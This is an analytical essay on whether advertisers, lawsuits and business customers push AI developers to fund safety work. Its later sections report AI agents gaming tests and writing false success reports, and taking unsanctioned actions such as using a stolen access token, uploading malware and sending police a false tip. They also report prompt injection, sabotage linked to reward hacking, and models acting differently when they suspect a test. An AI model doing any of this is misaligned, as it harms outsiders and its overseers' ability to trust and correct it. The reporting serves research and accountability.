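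Advertisers have sometimes pressed platforms to do more by withdrawing their money. In early 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were appearing on extremist YouTube videos, and companies such as AT&T and Johnson & Johnson suspended their spending. YouTube stopped placing ads on its smallest channels and gave advertisers more control. After advertisers withdrew again that November over videos involving children, YouTube announced that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. The boycotts seem to have increased spending on moderation, although politicians and journalists were also pressing for it. However, part of YouTube's response was to remove ads from videos while leaving the videos up.

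A boycott of Facebook in July 2020 achieved less. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a campaign against hate speech, and Facebook agreed to label some posts that broke its rules. But Facebook had about 9 million advertisers, and its ad revenue in the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. An owner who is willing to lose the money can also ignore a boycott. Many large advertisers left X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, and in 2024 X sued some of them.

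OpenAI's advertisers probably have little power over it too. If it had 20,000 of them, each would spend an average of $50,000 a year, and losing any one would hardly matter. Anthropic, by contrast, depends heavily on a few large customers. The largest brands surely spend far more than the average on ChatGPT, but they would still need to act together to pressure OpenAI. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that OpenAI's advertising executives rank advertisers' returns below the user's experience. They could hardly say this if a few advertisers held much power over them.

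The comparison with social media also fails because ChatGPT conversations are private. A journalist can find an extremist video, photograph the ad beside it and call the advertiser, but only one user sees an ad below a chat, and a person in crisis is unlikely to publish the conversation. Deleting a public post protects thousands of other readers, whereas the person most at risk in a private conversation is usually the user, who isn't helped by withholding an ad. OpenAI also bears more direct responsibility than a social network because its own model wrote half of the conversation. It can train the model to respond better, and a harmful reply that did become public could embarrass every brand that advertises on ChatGPT, including those whose ads did not appear near it.

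Advertisers can't check whether their ads appear in the wrong place, because OpenAI promises users that it won't show their conversations to advertisers. Advertisers see only total views and clicks. An independent auditor could sample conversations under strict confidentiality and report how many ads had appeared in the wrong place. Advertisers might well pay for such an audit, but it would cover only the ads unless someone also asked the auditor to judge ChatGPT's replies.

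## Harm to minors and vulnerable users as a cause of spending

Since 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI have announced a series of protections for teenagers in crisis, who bring AI developers almost no revenue. These teenagers probably use free plans, and OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Most of the pressure for these protections came from people who weren't customers, including bereaved parents, state attorneys general and regulators.

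### How many people a rare failure can reach

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025).

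| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Illustration, at 1 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column is only an illustration, because it applies the 2025 rates to ChatGPT's audience in autumn 2026 and the rates may have changed. The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign.

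Even the 2025 rates are uncertain, because small detection errors can distort estimates of a rare condition. If 0.10% of users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 other users would flag 0.15% of all users. Nearly half of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

The figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and a good reply may help them. But if 1% of 1.5 million suicidal users got a reply that made things worse, that would be 15,000 people a week. A start-up with a million users and the same rates would have 15 such cases a week. It might never hear of one, while OpenAI would have enough for lawyers to notice a pattern.

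### The lawsuits and inquiries

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide, and she alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had pushed him to it. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot had caused the death. Its terms were secret and still needed judges' approval, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's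 case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to end his life and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies causing his death. Raine appears to be one of many such cases that California's courts now handle together. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December, the same day that KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. One plaintiff is a father in Lebanon, so OpenAI's legal exposure in California extends beyond its American users.

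In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

A year later the FTC was investigating more broadly, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harms to consumers (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but Anthropic's shows that a developer can face a consumer investigation even if it sells mainly to businesses.

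Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. All nine cases were at an early stage when Bernard and Hendrix reviewed the new complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it encouraged dependence through imitated emotion and flattery, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

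A company can protect itself against a claim about false assurances by making its product safer or by promising less. Promising less is much cheaper, and it might leave parents better informed without making any conversation safer.

### Whether the spending came first

| Date | Pressure from outside | Company action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2024 | Garcia and other families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
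| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI admits weaknesses in its safeguards |
| September 2025 | FTC inquiry; parents testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI retrains its default model; Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI starts using age prediction |
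| January–March 2026 | OpenAI's advisers, and later staff and investors, object to erotic content | OpenAI shelves its plan for it in March |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; Meta settles claims over teenagers' use of social media | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| September–October 2026 | Wider FTC investigation; eight more states sue | OpenAI disputes a critical test of its teen protections |

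OpenAI announced many of its measures within weeks of bad news. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A week later, it set out a plan for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It published *Building towards age prediction* (2025) two weeks after that, on the day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to senators.

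But these dates show when OpenAI announced the work, which may have started earlier. OpenAI probably didn't come up with an age-prediction system in the three weeks after the Raines sued. It had already introduced break reminders, consulted physicians, and studied emotional dependence with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then, though, Garcia's case was well known and the sycophantic GPT-4o update had embarrassed OpenAI. The lawsuits very likely sped up and expanded the work, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have done nothing without them.

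Budgets and hiring dates would be better evidence. The companies haven't published them, but plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so the lawsuits may reveal how many people worked on suicide prevention before August 2025.

### Retraining the model

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025. Its staff first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and clinicians checked the guides. OpenAI then used them to train and score the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the method.

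| Subject | Undesired replies in live use, against the August version | Undesired replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Pass rate on difficult automated tests, August to October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Down 65% | Down 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | Down 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | Down 80% | Down 42% | 50% to 97% |

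These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured all of them itself. In the automated tests on severe symptoms, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. The clinicians saw a drop of only 39%. The two comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so their results needn't match. But a model should do well when it is graded against the same guides it was trained on, so the clinicians' figures are probably safer to rely on, although the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies.

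The pass rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A 9% failure rate on them doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users.

OpenAI hasn't published the cost. If each of the 170 clinicians worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, they would have cost $1.36 million, or about half a day of ChatGPT's ad revenue at the August 2026 rate. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, which follow its safety rules more consistently. If each of these replies cost ten times as much as a normal one, and OpenAI rerouted 0.09% of messages, the sum of its three estimates, its computing bill for replies would rise by about 0.8%. Engineers' salaries probably cost more than either. The total seems small for a company of OpenAI's size, so money is unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI didn't do this sooner.

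### Guessing a user's age

Protections for teenagers don't work if ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that uses signals such as the subjects a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, it moves the account to the teen version. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

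ChatGPT's system for identifying minors at times misclassified about 12% of them as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week, so that error rate would affect up to 12 million of them. Fewer would go without protection, because teenagers who give their real age when they sign up go straight into the teen version.

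Adults complain when ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes them for teenagers, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported. If the system wrongly flagged 2% of 900 million adults, it would put 18 million people in teen mode. Many would be annoyed, and some might cancel their subscriptions. A 14-year-old with an adult account has no reason to report the mistake. Customers' complaints therefore give OpenAI a reason to flag fewer people, while pressure to flag more comes only from parents, courts and regulators.

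*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test of the system by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Failing to act on a user's stated age is an obvious fault, but a week on a few new accounts can't give a general error rate, and paid testers may use the chatbot at different hours from schoolchildren.

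### Parental alerts and crisis referrals

OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts about signs of serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced additional alerts about eating disorders, stricter rules against romantic language and emotional dependence, and tools to discourage cheating on homework.

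Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the most detailed independent test. The group ran about 2,000 prompts before the teen version launched on 18 August and a similar number afterwards. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers posed as teenagers and spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. These conversations triggered no alerts to parent accounts. Across all its testing, the group received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of similar conversations, and two of them arrived hours or days late.

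OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have been done before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the testers don't say how many. The alerts may work better than the test suggests, though a parent who linked accounts during a crisis wouldn't have known about the delay.

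The group also took 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource, and compared the replies before and after the launch.

| Reply | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a particular kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
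| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point fall in the third row could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss as chance. The referral rate fell from 63% to 3% for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. Clinicians judged much of the advice itself sound. The underlying model may also have changed between July and September, so the teen settings aren't necessarily responsible for the differences.

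Tests of ChatGPT show commercial practices interfering with user protection. During a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, the sort of feedback OpenAI uses to improve its models. Teenagers also decide whether to keep using ChatGPT, even if their parents might prefer a tutor. OpenAI had promised to steer teenagers away from shortcuts, but ChatGPT completed all 80 of the assignments testers gave it outside Study mode, up from about 80% before the launch.

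Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep under-18s off the product, even though it receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, which could make it lenient.

### Character.AI gives up some of its users

Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the change in October 2025, began with a daily limit of two hours and ended the chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it would combine its own age-prediction model with outside checks.

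Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had called for a ban on minors that April, after finding that Character.AI and similar apps posed unacceptable risks to them. Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its users gave an age under 18. The ban would therefore have removed up to 2 million of its 20 million monthly users, plus any caught lying about their age. Independent tests of how many minors still get past the ban are hard to find.

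The ban is the clearest case here of a company giving up users for safety. The app sells attachment, so it may have been impossible to make a version for 14-year-olds that was both safe and worth using.

### Age checks and erotic content

OpenAI had a commercial use for age prediction as well. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system also lets the company "treat adults like adults". In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which surprised his staff. According to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report, he also suggested this would increase growth and revenue.

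In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the company's plan to allow erotic chats. Its members feared that the chats would foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get round the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead. It postponed the launch in early March, and by the end of the month it had paused the project indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Next Web (2026) put the age-check system's error rate at about 10% and described such errors as a legal and reputational danger, since several US states require or are considering age checks for adult material.

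For a few months, OpenAI needed better age prediction to earn new revenue from erotic content. This gave it a reason to invest in accuracy besides protecting teenagers in ordinary conversations. But it kept the system after shelving erotic content and made it the basis of ChatGPT for Teens, so the hope of new revenue can't have been its only motive. By March, however, OpenAI had already paid for most of the development, and keeping the system cost relatively little.

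The episode also suggests that new revenue isn't always bad for safety. A company that wants to sell something risky to adults first has to identify which users are children, and it can use the same tool to protect them elsewhere. But it may launch the product before the tool is good enough, as OpenAI seems to have come close to doing.

### Liability, reputation and regulation

The threat of liability is probably the strongest of the remaining motives, at least for suicide. If OpenAI settled all 33 coordinated cases for a hypothetical average of $10 million, it would pay $330 million, about four months of ad revenue at the August rate. Work that halved the number of future cases would easily pay for itself. Companies also settle to avoid handing over documents and facing a jury. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the two companies'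 decision to settle with social media firms' choice to fight similar claims in court.

Early improvements focused on suicide, the harm behind the most prominent lawsuits. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025, it found that suicide prevention had received the most attention and that the chatbots still missed warning signs of anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Those conditions and others like them affect about 20% of young people, so a company guided only by the amount of suffering might have spread its effort more evenly. But suicide is also the gravest outcome, so a company that cared only about its users might also have started there.

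A California law in force since January 2026 sets minimum safety requirements for companion chatbots. They must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind minors that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI and Character.AI had announced much of what the law requires before it took effect, perhaps because they expected it. The law doesn't specify how often the procedure must work, so a chatbot that names a hotline in 23% of serious cases might satisfy it as fully as one that does so in 90%.

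Reputation is harder to separate from the other causes of spending, because lawsuits and inquiries also make headlines. It may explain why OpenAI presents its protections as a named product with a launch date. Teenagers are future subscribers, and parents and schools can stop them from using the service. But a reputation for safety depends on what parents can see, and most can't tell whether an alert would arrive until they need one. Independent tests reduce this problem. Eight attorneys general and the FTC had all taken action against OpenAI within two weeks of this test, but they must have begun preparing well before it appeared, so it can't have caused their decisions.

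### Effects on work against other risks

Some of this work improves knowledge of how models behave in general. OpenAI found that a model that responds well to a first message can become less reliable after a long conversation, a problem that short safety tests would miss. OpenAI later built new tests from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its October models stayed over 95% reliable on them.

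OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, and the company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber risks. In its tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so adding them probably won't annoy customers or attract new ones.

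The overlap has limits. A suicidal user usually isn't trying to deceive the detector, while someone planning an attack is.

Protecting vulnerable users could also take people away from other work. Employing the clinicians doesn't reduce the number of alignment researchers, because the clinicians could not have done that research. Engineers who train models and build classifiers are scarcer, and a company is likely to assign them to a problem that led to a lawsuit over a child's death before a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. OpenAI hasn't published staff numbers by project, so outsiders can't tell whether it moved people or hired more. A count of safety staff by team, before and after August 2025, would answer most of the question.

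The states' lawsuits might have the opposite effect. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power as evidence that the company misled the public. The states also warn of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If a court accepted these arguments, consumer protection law would give OpenAI a financial reason to keep its promises about research that few consumers have heard of.

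## Demand for reliable agents and what it funds

Paying customers have a reason to want reliable agents, though they had little to do with the protections for teenagers. A business that gives an agent a long job loses money when the job goes wrong, and it often finds out within days. Agent reliability should therefore be the kind of alignment that customers are most willing to pay for.

### Why long jobs make errors expensive

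Suppose an agent moves a company's payroll records to a new system in 100 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the agent gets the whole job right about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
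| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a correct job is worth $500 and a botched one costs $200 to repair, cutting errors per step from 1% to 0.1% adds about $377 to the average value of a 100-step job. With the same stakes, the same improvement adds $6.30 to the average value of a single chatbot answer. Developers can therefore charge much more for reliability once their customers use agents.

This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't change the odds at step 11, but real mistakes often cluster. If an agent misunderstood 2% of its jobs, got half the steps wrong in each of those, and made no other mistakes, its success rate per step would be 99%. It would get 98% of its jobs right, however many steps each one took. Agents can also correct themselves, and one that corrected nine in ten of its mistakes would raise its success rate per step from 99% to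 99.9%. Buyers therefore learn more from success rates on whole jobs than from success rates per step.

An outside check can help even more. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days on a specialised platform, with a researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours using general tools and no direction from a researcher, though Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions, a one-sentence outline and 47 results from the first proof. One agent led the other 999, and all used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work.

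Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Some of this protection also made the team more productive. When agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved that problem and kept the agents apart. A business that wanted a thousand agents would pay for this isolation even without considering safety.

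The team wrote about 2 billion tokens, a third of the roughly 6 billion in the first attempt. At the price of $40 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of everything the agents read. Agents may perform worse without a leader and a fixed goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. It also reports that agents struggle to treat each other as peers with their own goals.

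Few businesses have work that a computer can check as thoroughly as it can check a proof. A payroll migration could pass every automatic test and still leave someone with the wrong pension. When tests can miss errors like this, the customer depends more on how the agent behaves.

### Prompt injection

An agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for an order from its user. If a company's coding agent obeys such a sentence, it might send the company's passwords to an attacker. The company bears that loss itself, and its security staff can often work out what happened, so it knows what protection to ask for. To meet this demand, developers pay for training on simulated attacks, classifiers that screen what agents read, and outside testers.

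Developers report their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covered.

An outside test in the same month was less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. That figure is the highest success rate of someone looking for a weakness in one set-up, while a system card covers attacks that the developer chose or commissioned. A company worried about a determined thief should give more weight to the 80%. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed, which in practice leaves customers to add any further protection.

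### Cheating on tests in code

When developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a program that tests the code. Suppose an agent has to write a postage calculator, and the tests cover five parcels. It could work out the rules, or write code that recognises the five parcels and returns the expected prices. Both would earn the reward, but the second would charge customers the wrong amount for almost any other parcel.

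The shop loses money and soon complains, so developers have a commercial reason to write tests that are harder to game and to fix training exercises that reward cheating. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove such exercises.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the most recent outside figures. On a benchmark of tasks that invite shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, almost entirely in two of the tasks. Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed grader on a separate programming task, and peralice thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

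Customers don't notice every shortcut. They can see at once whether code runs, but they may not discover a security flaw until someone breaks in. In June, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real tasks that involved repairing security flaws. The model produced working code in 59.8% of them but secure code in only 19.0%, and Compagna called its cheating a record. His employer, Endor Labs, sells security software and benefits from such findings.

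### False reports of finished work

An agent usually writes the report on its own work. If training rewards reports that look successful, the agent learns to write them even when it has failed. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings did this, reporting that failed bookings had gone through. A false report can do more harm than a reported failure because the customer acts on it. If an agent falsely reports that it tested a hospital's database backups, the hospital might not find out until it needs one.

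Customers value agents that report honestly on their work. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that an agent that admits what it doesn't know rebuilds trust. The article is marketing, but the claim is believable because Cognition's customers blame the company when Devin misleads them. This demand funds comparisons of agents' reports with logs of what they did, and training that rewards admitting failure.

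False reports are hard to count because a grader has to catch them first. peralice initially thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, because the model's explanations were so convincing. But the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. peralice was looking for cheating and nearly missed it, so a busy customer would probably miss it.

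### Actions beyond the task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups the things its models did without permission during tests and internal work into four categories. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

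Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an incident involving Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip about someone seen near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit filling in forms. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

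Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. Customers pay for something close to this. During one researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The project could then go ahead, but the agency lost the fee. A business whose agent did the same would have no reason to complain unless someone found out, and training the agent to stop at such obstacles could mean it finishes fewer jobs.

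The October report gives no overall rate, and Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure for more extreme conditions. In hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

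The incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July also happened during hacking exercises, but in those the internet connection was a mistake. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because an agent doing office work has much less opportunity and reason to do anything similar.

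Anthropic spent heavily on its response. It searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases and gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. It also built monitors that block dangerous actions and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), is modifying its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company briefly stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. Most of the known victims were outsiders, so the risk of losing sales can't fully explain the response. But a reputation for agents that break into computers would badly hurt a company that sells agents to banks, and in this case customers and outsiders had similar interests.

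### From cheating to wider misalignment

Customers' dislike of cheating could be even more useful if cheating leads to worse behavior. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that means success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real exercises from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

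The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

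After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A one-line change to the instructions during reinforcement learning worked much better. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Their explanation is that a model that has learned from human writing that cheating is wrong may start to behave badly in general if it cheats anyway, and that permission to cheat breaks the link between the two.

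The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and picked exercises that allowed it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a normal training run. Anthropic later investigated why Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that its hacking was real. It found examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, but, somewhat reassuringly, they didn't become more common as training went on.

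If cheating spreads this way, a customer who pays for an agent that doesn't cheat on code also pays for some protection against sabotage. But the one-line fix gave that protection without stopping the cheating, and the chat training improved conversations but left the agent dangerous. A developer can therefore improve what customers see without making the model much safer, or the other way round.

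### Investment in interpretability and agent testing

Some investors expect businesses to pay for interpretability, the study of the internal activity that produces a model's answers. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research, raised $50 million in April 2025, some of it from Anthropic, and $150 million more in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It has worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre that wanted to know what its model Evo 2 had learned from genomes.

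A drug company might pay Goodfire to find a new sign of disease inside a medical model. The same methods could help search an agent for a hidden goal, so the drug company would be helping to fund a safety tool. But finding one useful pattern is easier than showing that a dangerous one is absent. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity after the July incident, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. A bank couldn't yet make a test like that a requirement for buying an agent.

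Agent testing is closer to an ordinary business. In September 2025 the network company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which attacks customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and sells defences for them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes similar testing software, and build it into its platform for business agents. These tools are good at finding failures that the customer can describe in advance, such as leaking a password, but it is much harder to test for a failure nobody has thought of. For example, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet, and its audits before release did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do in one.

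### Whether the market will fund alignment

One reason to expect demand for reliable agents to fund alignment research is that customers can't check a thousand steps by hand. For long jobs, they need an agent that does what they would want when they aren't looking, which is close to the definition of alignment. A developer that could supply such an agent would win customers from its rivals, so competition should fund the research.

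This happened before with training on human ratings, which began partly as alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method soon became a standard part of building chatbots. The failures that customers notice can also reveal larger dangers. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, moving it from "very low" to "low".

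Critics reply that customers pay to remove the failures they can see. A model that behaved well only when someone was checking would pass their tests and look reliable. peralice found some evidence of such behavior by adding one line to a coding task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
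| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A buyer who announced the test would conclude that the new version cheats about an eighth as often as the old one, while a buyer who didn't would find that it cheats more than half as often. The new version is better either way, but the first buyer would pay for a larger improvement than they would get in use. The experiment covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

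Anthropic's audits point to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the company found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a good audit result is hard to interpret.

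Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm from its hacking when told that no outside observer would see its answer. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

Customers would eventually discover some of this for themselves. If an agent scored well on benchmarks but cheated on a third of ordinary jobs, thousands of companies would end up with broken code, and many would switch to a rival. The critics' reply is therefore weak for common failures. It is much stronger for a model that also behaves well in ordinary work and would act differently only in a rare situation where it could do great and lasting damage, because customers would have nothing to complain about until the damage was done.

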